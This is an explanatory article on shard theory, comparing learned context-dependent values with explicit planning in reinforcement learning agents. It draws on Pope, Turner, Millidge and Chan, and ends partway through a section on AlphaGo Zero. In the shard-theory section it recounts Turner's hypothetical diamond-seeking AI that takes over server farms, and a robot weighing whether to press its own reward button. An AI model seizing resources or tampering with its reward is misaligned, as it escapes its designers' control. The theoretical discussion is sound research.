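# Shard theory and consequentialist reasoning: whether learned, context-dependent values can replace explicit search in capable agents, and how to test it

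## Two ways for a trained agent to choose an action

Shard theory is an account of how learning systems, including human brains and artificial neural networks, come to make decisions. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as a contribution to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. They hold that training leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, each most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. On the rival account, an agent predicts where each of its options would lead, scores the results by a single objective and takes the best option. The difference matters most when an agent's surroundings change, because the two accounts then imply different behaviour.

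Both accounts draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A toy world is enough to introduce its small vocabulary.

### The basic terms in a five-cell corridor

A gridworld is a small simulated world of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In a simple example, five cells sit in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the agent starts in cell 1. The definitions that follow come from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook.

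The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, which here is only its cell number. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here left or right; moving into the end wall leaves it where it is. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each move. In this corridor it is 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The definition leaves open how the agent computes this mapping, which is what most of the dispute over shard theory is about. Sutton and Barto count both a lookup table and an extensive search as policies.

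Later reward usually counts for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the *return* from time *t* onward is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy is "always go right". Then cell 4 has value 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.729. Only one move in the corridor earns a reward, so the values of cells 1 to 3 are entirely predictions of that reward.

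An action in a state can also have a value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Going right from cell 2 is worth 0.81, while going left is worth about 0.66 because the agent ends up in cell 1 and has to walk back.

### Model-free and model-based learning

A *model-free* agent learns its values or its policy straight from experience. Q-learning, the textbook case, keeps a table of Q-values and adjusts one entry after each move:

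$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If every entry in the table starts at zero, the first successful run through the corridor changes only the entry for going right from cell 4. The next run can change the entry for cell 3, so nonzero values spread back toward the start one cell per run.

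A *model-based* agent plans with a world model, meaning whatever in the agent lets it predict what will follow from an action. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review spanning AI and neuroscience, describes the trade-off between using a world model and using stored values as one of caching. With enough computing time, an agent can use a world model to answer almost any query about the future. Stored values are fast to use but cover only the queries for which the agent stored them. If someone blocks a route, the world model needs only a local correction, whereas many stored values become wrong at once.

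Planning can also reduce the experience an agent needs. Sutton and Barto tested a family of agents called Dyna in a maze with 47 open cells. The version without planning needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal paths, while a version that made 50 simulated updates from its world model after every real move needed three episodes.

The label "model-based" is too coarse here, though, because an agent can have a good world model and still not consult it when choosing an action. A Dyna agent, for example, plans in the background. It uses simulated moves to improve its table between real moves, then just reads the table when it acts. Sutton and Barto distinguish this from decision-time planning, which begins when the agent encounters a state and ends when it chooses one action.

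### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), work done at the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation by what a system does when it chooses. Direct optimisation computes the best response to each case as it arises. Amortised optimisation trains a function to output good answers and afterwards only evaluates that function.

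The notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, makes the difference easy to see. Let *x* be the problem at hand, *y* a candidate answer and *f*(*y*; *x*) the cost of that answer. Direct optimisation solves

$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

each time a new *x* turns up. In the corridor, *x* is the agent's cell, *y* is a move, and *f* is the negative of the move's value. Amortised optimisation solves a different problem, once, during training:

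$$\theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\, f(\hat{y}_{\theta}(x);x)$$

Here ŷ with subscript θ is a function, typically a neural network, with adjustable parameters θ, and *p*(*x*) is the distribution of problems in training. When a new *x* arrives, the agent outputs the function's answer without evaluating *f*. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, and here it means that the computation done in training is spread over every later use. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

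Millidge describes the training data as a set of problems with known solutions. But the formula above scores the function's answers by the objective itself, so, as *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) notes, the solutions don't have to be supplied. That suits reinforcement learning, where a list of correct moves is rarely available.

Training pushes the function toward good answers on problems drawn from *p*(*x*), the training distribution, and nothing in the formula constrains it elsewhere. An amortised agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation therefore depends on how its network generalises. A direct optimiser with an accurate world model and enough computing time can find a good answer in a situation unlike any it has met, and for the same reason its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. Millidge thinks shard theory mainly describes amortised agents.

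The boundary between direct and amortised optimisation is less sharp than the formulas suggest. DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats them as ends of a spectrum, and a commenter there objected that a language model set to output its top-scoring word also takes a maximum. A Q-learning agent does too when it picks the larger of two table entries, yet Millidge classes Q-learning as amortised. That seems right, because the entries already contain the result of past optimisation and the agent predicts nothing when it compares them. The distinction therefore depends on where the compared values come from, not on whether the agent takes a maximum.

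The training method also doesn't determine whether an agent uses direct or amortised optimisation. Amortised training could produce a network that runs a direct optimiser internally, if solving each problem afresh is the best way to output good answers. Millidge thought the networks of the time were poorly suited to this because they lacked the repeated steps that search seems to need. Some readers of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* thought he was overconfident about what search requires.

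### Identical steps from different machinery

One agent in the corridor has a table of four cached heuristics, which are stored links from situation to action that it uses without predicting outcomes. The table lists "go right" for each of cells 1 to 4. A second agent has a world model and no table. In cell 1, it generates all 16 sequences of four moves and predicts where each would end. Only right-right-right-right reaches cell 5, for a return of 0.729, and the other fifteen return nothing. The agent steps right, then plans again from cell 2.

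Both agents walk 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on every run. Their success rates, path lengths and rewards are identical, and more runs would not change that. Timing their decisions might distinguish them in this toy example, but it would help little with a neural network that does the same amount of arithmetic on every input. So competence at reaching a goal is not evidence of planning toward it, at least where the agent could have memorized the moves.

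The two methods can lead to different choices when the agent learns about a change away from the choice it affects. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an imaginary rat in a maze that forks twice. Going left and then right leads to a reward of 4, left-left gives 0, right-left gives 2 and right-right gives 3. A rat with accurate stored values and a rat with a world model both go left and then right. An experimenter then places each rat directly in the best goal box, where it finds that the reward has dropped from 4 to 1. The rat with a world model can switch to right-right on its next run. The rat with stored values still has a high value for turning left at the first fork, and has to walk the maze again, possibly many times, before that value falls.

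Adams and Dickinson ran a version of this test on rats in 1981, in an experiment that Sutton and Barto describe. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever and made some of the rats sick after they ate the pellets. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never led to sickness. Adams repeated the procedure in 1982 and found that rats with 100 rewarded presses in training cut back sharply, while rats with 500 did not. The standard interpretation is that the rats first pressed the lever with its outcome in mind, and that long practice turned pressing into a habit, though not all psychologists accept that the rats were planning. If the interpretation is right, an animal can go from considering consequences to ignoring them without any visible change in the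 trained behaviour.

### Planners that use learned guesses

The computation needed for full planning grows quickly with the number of moves. Crossing a corridor of 21 cells takes at least 20 moves, and there are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 left-or-right moves. In practice, systems that plan almost always rely on learned components as well. Millidge describes the usual arrangement, in which a learned policy provides a starting point for the search and a learned value function estimates the value of the parts of the future that the planner does not simulate.

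The five-cell corridor shows how the value function helps. Let the planner look only two moves ahead from cell 1. None of the four possible plans reaches the reward, so on simulation alone they tie at zero. Now let it add the learned value of the cell where each plan stops, discounted by two steps:

| Plan | Ends in | Learned value of that cell | Score (0.81 × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
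| right, left | cell 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| left, right | cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| left, left | cell 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 |

The planner compares four plans instead of sixteen before moving right, and it would still need to compare only four in the 21-cell corridor. The strongest chess and Go programs have used more elaborate versions of this scheme.

This agent is direct for two moves and amortised beyond them. If the reward disappears from a cell within two moves and the world model reflects the change, the simulation accounts for it at once. If the change is further away, any error in the stored values affects the agent's choice. Deeper search reduces this dependence on stored values, and Sutton and Barto point out that searching to the end of the episode removes it, provided that the world model is right. However, deeper search takes more time. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with learned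 values, chose better moves the deeper it searched, but took longer over each.

Another intermediate design caches predictions rather than values. The *successor representation*, which Carvalho and colleagues review, stores for each state how much the agent can expect to visit every other state, discounted by delay. To choose, the agent multiplies those stored expectations by the current rewards. If the reward in cell 5 doubled, the computed value of cell 1 would double too, without the agent having to walk through the cells again. But if a wall were added between cells 3 and 4, the stored expectations would be wrong until the agent relearned them. An experimenter who changed only the rewards would therefore see behavior that looked like planning.

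### What "consequentialist" means

Writers on AI alignment often call an agent *consequentialist* if, at decision time, it predicts what each option leads to and chooses by evaluating those outcomes. This meaning is separate from the ethical doctrine of the same name, on which an act is right or wrong according to its results. A burglar who compares escape routes before picking a window is choosing in a consequentialist way, while a generous person who gives out of habit is not, even if the gift does a lot of good.

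People often confuse predicting outcomes with evaluating them in the same way everywhere. A definition from the earlier literature on learned optimisation, which a reader quoted under DragonGod's summary, combines the two by saying that an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective function explicitly represented inside it. But an agent can do one without the other. For example, a planner could head for cell 5 when a lamp in the corridor is lit and for cell 1 when it is dark, even though the lamp doesn't affect where moves lead or what reward they give. This planner predicts outcomes on every move, but it has no fixed objective, meaning a single evaluation of outcomes that holds in every situation. An agent using the table of four cached heuristics always goes to the same place but predicts nothing. Asking whether an agent is "really" a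 consequentialist therefore combines two questions: whether it predicts outcomes when it chooses, and whether it judges them by one fixed standard.

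## What shard theory claims about how agents decide

Millidge's view that shard theory mainly describes amortised agents fits only the theory's account of early learning. In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that starts with reflexes and later acquires a planner. The learned influences that once triggered the reflexes then affect which plan the agent picks.

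They call each of these influences a *shard*. A shard is most active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Researchers call this strengthening credit assignment. With repetition, the person acquires a friendship shard.

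Shard theory's proponents start from people because they think people and AI systems learn in similar ways. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that learns to like juice. They assume that its cortex starts out more or less random, that it learns to predict its own sensory input, and that built-in circuits reward the taste of sugar. They doubt that genes could build in a desire for juice itself, because the genome can't encode where in the brain the concept of juice will end up.

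At some point juice reaches the baby's mouth, and the reward strengthens whatever impulse came just before. The baby develops a reflex to grab juice and drink it when it is in front of them. This reflex is a cached heuristic, like the entries in the corridor agent's table.

Later, the baby has a rudimentary world model and can represent juice that is within reach but out of sight. One day it happens to turn around, sees a pouch, and gets the juice through its old reflex. The reward also strengthens turning around when the baby believes that juice is behind it. After many such episodes, the baby's heuristics respond to what it believes about the room as well as to what it sees. The baby still doesn't have to predict anything, because a heuristic like "juice behind me, so turn" links a believed situation to a movement.

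A different kind of rule uses prediction. In Pope and Turner's example, if the baby predicts that motor command 5214 will bring a juice pouch into view, it executes the command. They think the baby can learn such rules because it already has most of what it needs, having been learning all along how its movements affect its sensory input. Reward strengthens the rules that help the baby get juice, and together these rules form a crude planning algorithm.

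By then the baby has other shards too. If it is drawn both to the pouch and to a friendly adult, it may turn back and forth between them and reach neither. Learning should discourage this dithering and favour a planner that settles on one course. Pope and Turner describe shards as *bidding* for or against plans, meaning that they make the planner more or less likely to choose those plans. When the juice shard is active, it raises the chance of plans that would have led to juice in the past, and perhaps lowers the chance of plans without juice. Bidding is a metaphor, and a shard doesn't need to reason to influence the planner in this way.

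Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells the same story about an imaginary AI whose designers reward it for approaching diamonds. Its first diamond shard is simply "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". Much later the AI takes over server farms, although no reward ever reinforced that behavior. Turner's explanation is that by then the AI drafts partial plans and predicts their consequences with its world model, while the diamond shard modifies the drafts to increase the expected number of diamonds. Even the heuristics can trigger a search. In one of his examples, when the AI meets a person in a certain mood, a rule makes it look four steps ahead for ways to please them and give up after 15 time steps.

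In shard theory, a mature agent considers consequences, and its shards influence how it judges them. A table of stored responses could not come up with a plan for server farms. The slogan "shards instead of consequences" therefore describes only the earliest stage of an agent's development, when a baby grabs what it sees.

### Why the shard attaches to juice and not to reward

In the baby's life so far, juice and the reward for sugar have always come together. A baby that had learned to seek the reward itself would have behaved the same way, so the example needs a further argument for why the shard attaches to juice.

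Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes that argument. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without getting the reward. The definition is behavioural, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

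Turner then considers what a reward does during learning. In his example, someone goes for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers a reward. Just before the reward, the person was thinking that the pizza shop was nearby, that the evening would be fun, and that the slice was close enough to bite. Credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. It would also strengthen the thought "this will be so rewarding" if the person had it. But an agent at the start of training has no concept of its own reward, so Turner argues that its first values form around things like pizza or juice.

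Turner imagines a robot whose trainers press a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, and considers pressing it itself. It evaluates this plan with the values it already has, which concern rubbish. It predicts that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, so that less rubbish would end up in the bin, and therefore leaves the button alone.

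This step depends on prediction. A robot with only cached heuristics might hit the button by accident, receive a reward, and then press it more and more. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing would do. The argument therefore applies only once the agent has a planner.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who wrote a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, argued by contrast that reinforcement learning selects for agents that get more reward. He reasoned that when there are few training tasks, many things coincide with reward and an agent can value any of them. As the tasks become more varied, fewer things coincide with reward on all of them, so in his view an agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in loses out to one that pursues some representation of the reward.

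Turner replied that selection for reward is just as much selection for anything that correlates with it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects too. He also objected that agents often don't maximise reward even in training, because training can only reinforce what an agent has done. Suppose AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, could earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 exact moves. It would almost certainly never find that sequence, so the points would never affect what it learned.

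Chan's argument is stronger when training is varied and the agent explores widely, while Turner's is strongest for an agent that forms its values early, from a few kinds of reward. In the discussion of Chan's summary, Turner gave estimates that were more moderate than his title suggests. He saw a 2 to 5 percent chance that agents decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60 percent chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

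The scope of the argument is also disputed. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in favour of actions that led to reward. The essay prompted a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which cites the writer Gwern's argument against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment and is defined as maximising reward. He doubts it for programs that combine tree search with a learned value network, and suspects that the answer depends on how much of an agent's computation is search at decision time. In 2025 he also conceded that, because a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, it could have thoughts about reward early enough for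 reinforcement learning to strengthen them.

Even if Turner is right, a trained agent could still have a fixed objective. A planner that maximised juice in every situation would not be a reward optimiser, but it would judge all outcomes by one standard. His argument is about what an agent comes to value, and it leaves open whether those values change with the situation.

### Three models of choice

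Three models are needed to keep these possibilities apart. In *model A*, the agent has only cached heuristics. Every action *a* has some strength *h* in the present situation, and the agent takes the strongest:

$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{a} h(a, \text{context})$$

The context can include beliefs about things out of sight, such as the juice behind the baby. Model A excludes only predictions made at decision time about an action's consequences.

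In *model B*, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and its shards judge that outcome, with weights that depend on context:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \sum_i w_i(\text{context}) \cdot v_i(\text{predicted outcome})$$

Here *vᵢ* is how much shard *i* favours the outcome, negative if the shard counts against it, and *w* is how active the shard is in the situation where the agent is choosing. Each term of the sum is one shard's bid. The agent picks the plan with the highest score.

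In *model C*, the agent also predicts outcomes but judges them by a fixed objective *U*:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = U(\text{predicted outcome})$$

This example uses invented numbers to show how models B and C differ. The baby has a juice shard and a company shard, and it considers three plans. In the last three columns, the weight on juice comes before the weight on company.

| Plan | Juice value | Company value | Pouch in full view (3, 1) | Neither stands out (2, 2) | Adult singing (1, 3) |
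|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl to the pouch and drink | 1 | 0 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Take the pouch to the adult | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 | **2.6** | 2.7 |

The baby makes the same predictions in all three situations but chooses differently each time. When neither the pouch nor the adult stands out, it picks the compromise, which neither shard alone would rank highest. A baby that fits model C, with weights fixed at 2 and 2, would take the pouch to the adult every time. In this sense, model C is the special case of model B in which context doesn't affect the weights.

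A switch of plan isn't enough to rule out model C, however. If the baby didn't know about the pouch until it came into view, its predictions changed, and a fixed objective explains the new choice just as well. To test model C, the context must change while every predicted outcome stays the same. Even then, model C could fit any evidence if its objective took the context as an input, because "juice while an adult is singing" would count as a different outcome from "juice in silence". To prevent this, *U* may depend only on what a plan leads to, not on the circumstances in which the agent is choosing.

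Turner's diamond AI fits model B for much of its development. When it is near diamonds, a subshard for looking at them becomes active, and the AI may go and look at them and miss a limited-time chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, even though it could have acquired those first and then come back to look. In Turner's story, the AI eventually removes such conflicts by merging its shards into one goal. Until then, it needs to predict how the weights of its shards will change to plan well. Turner compares it to someone who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If they don't foresee that walking past the bag will make them want some, they will wrongly expect to leave the house without eating any.

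Turner drew a related distinction in a discussion of a maze-solving network, after a commenter predicted that the consequentialist view would outperform the shard view for agents at or even below human level. Turner replied that shard agents "can be very consequentialist", because an agent can choose based on modelled consequences without running a fairly crisp search for an objective that stays the same across situations, as model C does. He offered to bet that the shard view better predicts people, and even the language model GPT-4. He also complained that he often couldn't tell what internal structure the other side had in mind. If by "consequentialist" they meant only that an agent predicts outcomes before choosing, they and Turner did not disagree about mature agents.

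Fabien Roger compared Pope and Turner's account to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which has one network output for choosing moves and another for estimating value. As he read it, shard theory replaces the value output with a collection of shards, and he doubted that this leads to any new predictions. He has a point about behaviour, because a single network that receives both the context and the predicted outcome can compute any sum of bids. Model B therefore requires only that the agent predict outcomes and that its evaluation of them shift with context. It doesn't specify whether the agent has separate parts, and behaviour alone can't show whether there is a distinct juice circuit.

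### Chan's nine theses

Chan divided shard theory into nine theses:

1. Agents are well described as made up of shards.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, rather than raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues.
5. Shards that behave like agents will end up in control.
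6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes, and relatively little on its architecture.
7. Designers can still shape those values reliably through their choice of rewards.
8. *Goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations while pursuing a goal other than the one its training rewarded, is not a problem that alignment researchers need to solve separately.
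9. The theory is a good account of how people form their values.

Chan agreed that researchers need a more detailed picture of agents than a single rational maximiser, but he wasn't convinced that shards are the right level of description. He called the claim about architecture very controversial.

The thesis about bidding goes beyond the formula of model B because a shard can affect which plans the agent thinks of as well as how it scores them. It does this by learned tricks, without planning of its own. In Chan's example, a juice shard brings a memory of drinking juice to the baby's attention. If this has led to more juice in the past, reinforcement will have made the shard good at producing that memory at the right moment. If nothing similar has happened before, the shard is no more likely to try it than any other random act. Chan found no specific claims about the form of the bids, the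 weight of each shard or how the planner combines them, and a weighted sum is just the simplest possibility.

Under the fifth thesis, some shards have far greater abilities. An *agentic* shard has a specific goal and behaves strategically in all contexts to achieve it. In Chan's example, a shard for staying healthy steers someone away from the sweet shop so that the shard for sweets never becomes active. The shard for sweets then earns no reward and gradually loses influence. In Chan's toy calculation, every shard has a strength, and the softmax function converts these strengths into the probabilities that the agent follows each shard. With two shards of equal strength, the agent follows each half the time. If reward raises the strength of one by 3 and the other's stays the same, the probability of following the other drops to about 5 percent. Chan thought that agents would become more coherent,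 but he was unsure whether this would happen through such a takeover or through shards merging.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the ninth thesis, arguing that many human values are highly heritable, which he thinks contradicts the claim that people learn their values from reward. Turner answered that mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes probably don't encode it directly, and that genes could affect values by adjusting how the brain learns.

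Evidence on how people learn gives the theory partial support. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), a review of psychology and neuroscience, found that the theory's emphasis on context is consistent with what researchers know about conditioning. But it found that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than the theory suggests. If they do, people's values would carry over to unfamiliar situations more readily than the theory implies.

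### Identifying a shard, and the missing middle stage

Chan's main objection was that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Without these, a defender can attribute almost any behaviour to some shard after the fact. Chan asked for a formal model, even a toy one, and proposed looking for shards inside small trained networks. A commenter doubted that the tools for inspecting networks were good enough yet.

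Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) interprets a shard more concretely, as a loosely coupled subnetwork that favours some behaviour. The subnetwork becomes more active the more the current state resembles states that led to reward, and it competes with other subnetworks over the agent's output. Millidge contrasts this with "one big circuit", in which every reward slightly alters the whole network and no part is separable. A network might also first identify which past situation the current one resembles, then produce only the matching action.

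Millidge considered these questions testable, and the evidence in 2022 was mixed. In a well-studied image classifier, the features at each layer depend on a great many features in the layer below, so the network looks like one big circuit. Researchers had found circuits that were more self-contained in language models, though they understood those models less well. Almost no one had studied reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients, the case that mattered most.

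Even a clear success in this search would establish only part of the theory, because Millidge's subnetworks favour actions and so belong to a model A agent. A shard in model B favours predicted outcomes, so a researcher looking for one would also have to find the predictions it responds to.

When another reader asked the theory's proponents for falsifiable predictions, the answer was that its assumptions are the best targets for testing. For example, if the brain did not use reinforcement learning, the theory's reasoning would fail. Direct tests on people are difficult because a person's shards should depend sensitively on a lifetime of rewards that no experimenter has recorded. The answer is therefore fair for people but weak for artificial agents, since their developers can record every reward and train the same agent again with a different history.

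Another critic thought the theory skips its most important stage, which is how rules as simple as "if a diamond is near, go to it" develop into competing shards that have beliefs and desires and even negotiate with each other. The critic added that if the shards are themselves rational agents, the theory has only moved the problem of explaining an agent to the shards inside it.

A proponent of the theory replied that the gap was smaller than this suggested but still substantial, and pointed to the part of the juice story in which predictive rules build up into a crude planner. That part explains how prediction could enter, but it explains much less about how several shards come to share a planner, beyond the claim that learning penalises dithering. The proponent also mentioned unpublished models, a research idea for how values might negotiate, and an attempt to write pseudocode for a shard-based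 planner that reflects on itself.

Neuroscience has a candidate mechanism for a simpler kind of bidding. One reader of the juice essay pointed to Stephan Guyenet's description of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate brain regions each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and send signals of varying strength to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through and holds back the rest. This explains how an animal with many cached heuristics avoids acting on all of them at once. But these bids are for immediate behaviours, so the lamprey doesn't have to predict and weigh the outcomes of several plans, the ability that the juice story explains least.

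The proponent conceded that rational agency was not quite the right description of shards, and that it was unclear in which respects they were agentic. Model B works without settling this, because the planner makes the predictions and a shard only has to respond to them. But the thesis that agentic shards take control needs an answer, since it relies on shards that act strategically in every context.

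## When search beats learned heuristics

Unlike agents that fit model A, agents that fit models B and C predict outcomes when they choose, which takes time. Search tends to be worth the time when situations are unlike those in training, the world has changed since training, many parts interact, mistakes are permanent, or the agent has time to think. Heuristics do better when the task is familiar, time is short or the world model is poor. These conditions don't help us choose between B and C, since both describe planners.

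### A trillion layouts

A 10 by 10 gridworld in which 40 of the cells may or may not contain a wall has 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, about 1.1 trillion. An agent trained on a million layouts would have seen less than a millionth of them, so a table of memorised routes would almost never help it.

Breadth-first search solves every layout that has a solution. It lists the cells one move from the agent, then the cells one move from those, and so on until it reaches the goal. It skips any cell already on the list, so it visits at most 100 cells in any of the trillion layouts.

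The walls add so little work to the search because they never change. Parts that the agent can change add much more. If the 40 walls were doors, the search might have to consider every combination of open and shut doors for every cell. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, has the same difficulty. Four boxes and a player can occupy an open 10 by 10 board in about 376 million ways. That is too many to memorise and a lot to search blindly, so a practical solver has to learn which positions to look at first.

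A heuristic can still handle a trillion layouts if they share compressible structure, meaning that a short rule works in most of them. "Step towards the goal" works in an open room of any size but fails in a dead end. If the goal is to the east and the agent is in a pocket that opens only to the west, the rule keeps the agent against the east wall. "Keep one hand on the wall" gets it out of the pocket, often by a long route, but can miss the goal when some walls aren't connected to the rest.

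Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, compared the same learned heuristic with and without search. They trained a network to estimate how many steps would remain to the goal after each action. Without search, the agent took the action with the lowest estimate at every step. With search, the estimates guided a search that kept a list of possible continuations and always extended the most promising one.

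| Task | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10, four boxes | 68% | 100% |
| PushWorld, basic level | 47% | 100% |

In Blocksworld, the agent restacks blocks into given towers. A short rule solves it: put every misplaced block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. The network trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks and solved problems with as many as 488. Aichmüller and colleagues point out that no perfect general policy exists for a problem as hard as Sokoban. There, search compensated for the learned policy's shortcomings, expanding only 207 positions per puzzle on average.

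Search did worse in Blocksworld partly because large problems have so many possible actions. In the hardest problem of another task in the same benchmark, the agent has 46,703,541 options for its first move. The learned scores were also better at ranking the actions available in one situation than at comparing situations far apart. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action needs only the ranking, but search also needs the comparisons, which got worse first on problems much larger than those in training. Search therefore has an advantage on unfamiliar problems only if the estimates that guide it stay accurate there.

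The heuristic was also trained using search in both modes, so "without search" describes only how the agent chose its actions after training. On PushWorld, a relative of Sokoban with odd-shaped blocks, this heuristic alone solved 93 of 200 puzzles. Two agents that other researchers had trained with model-free reinforcement learning solved 20 and 11.

### Unfamiliar and altered worlds

In an unfamiliar situation, a heuristic has to generalise from good moves in training to good moves now. Generalising is easier for a planner's world model, because it only has to predict one step at a time, and the rules for a single step often stay the same even when the best move changes. In chess, for example, a bishop moves diagonally even in positions unlike any seen in training.

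*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that tracks chess positions itself, so its world model is learned. The model updated the position correctly 99.6 percent of the time on randomly generated boards that never occur in normal play, compared with 100.0 percent on puzzles. It also played better as it wrote out larger search trees before moving, although the largest trees were only two moves deep, with four options at each point.

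When the world changes after training, a local correction is enough for a world model but not for stored values. Suppose a wall fills the sixth row of the 10 by 10 grid except for a gap at its left end, and the goal is on the far side. If the gap moves to the right end, only two cells of the map change, but the distance to the goal changes for 45 of the 50 cells on the near side.

A heuristic that takes the map as input avoids some of this problem. If the gap moved during training, the network may have learned to head for wherever the gap is. Changes after training hurt heuristics most when they affect a feature that stayed constant throughout training, because training never required the network to adjust its moves to that feature.

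### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must take 100 steps and has a 99 percent chance of choosing each one correctly, independently of the others. If any wrong step ruins the attempt, as pushing a box into the wrong corner does in Sokoban, the agent's chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To succeed 90 percent of the time, it would have to choose correctly on about 99.9 percent of steps.

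If each mistake only sends the agent back one cell, the same error rate increases the average number of steps it needs to arrive from 100 to about 102. The agent would get the same score in both worlds on a test that measures only how often it picks the right move.

Search helps an agent avoid permanent mistakes because it can simulate them first. This works only if the search is deep enough to reach the point where the damage shows and the world model predicts that damage. Errors in the world model also compound. If an agent predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and carries out a 100-step plan without checking its progress, its chance of getting through without a wrong prediction is again 37 percent. Replanning after every step corrects many of these errors, but it cannot undo a permanent one, such as pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban.

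### When the heuristic is the better choice

On a familiar task, search may only recompute what the agent already has in store. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, put a price on that. In their setting every step the agent takes costs one unit of time, and every step it plans ahead costs a further α units. Planning and walking a route of *k* steps therefore costs (1 + α)*k*. If the heuristic would reach the same place in *m* steps, planning saves time only when

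$$m > (1+\alpha)\,k$$

With α at 0.5, planning a 20-step route and walking it takes 30 units. A heuristic that arrives in 25 steps is better than planning, while one that takes 60 is much worse. Time pressure raises α, which makes longer detours acceptable. A heuristic that never arrives is worse than planning at any finite α, which is why dead ends and permanent mistakes matter so much.

The agent's world model also has to be good enough to plan with. Carvalho and colleagues note that planning methods have done well in Go and chess but had only limited success on a wider range of problems such as video games, where a good world model is hard to learn and there are far more possible situations. Chance and hidden information also make planning harder. A planner that can't see the whole state has to plan for every state it might be in, a problem Millidge stresses in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised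 Optimization*. Even if proofs show that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, that model may be too inaccurate or too slow for search to be worthwhile.

### Go and chess, with search and without

Board games suit search unusually well because the rules are exact, nothing is hidden and moves are permanent. Researchers have also put the most effort into learned heuristics for these games.

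*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its network guides a tree search by giving each move a probability and estimating who will win. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's moves. The improved network then guides a stronger search.

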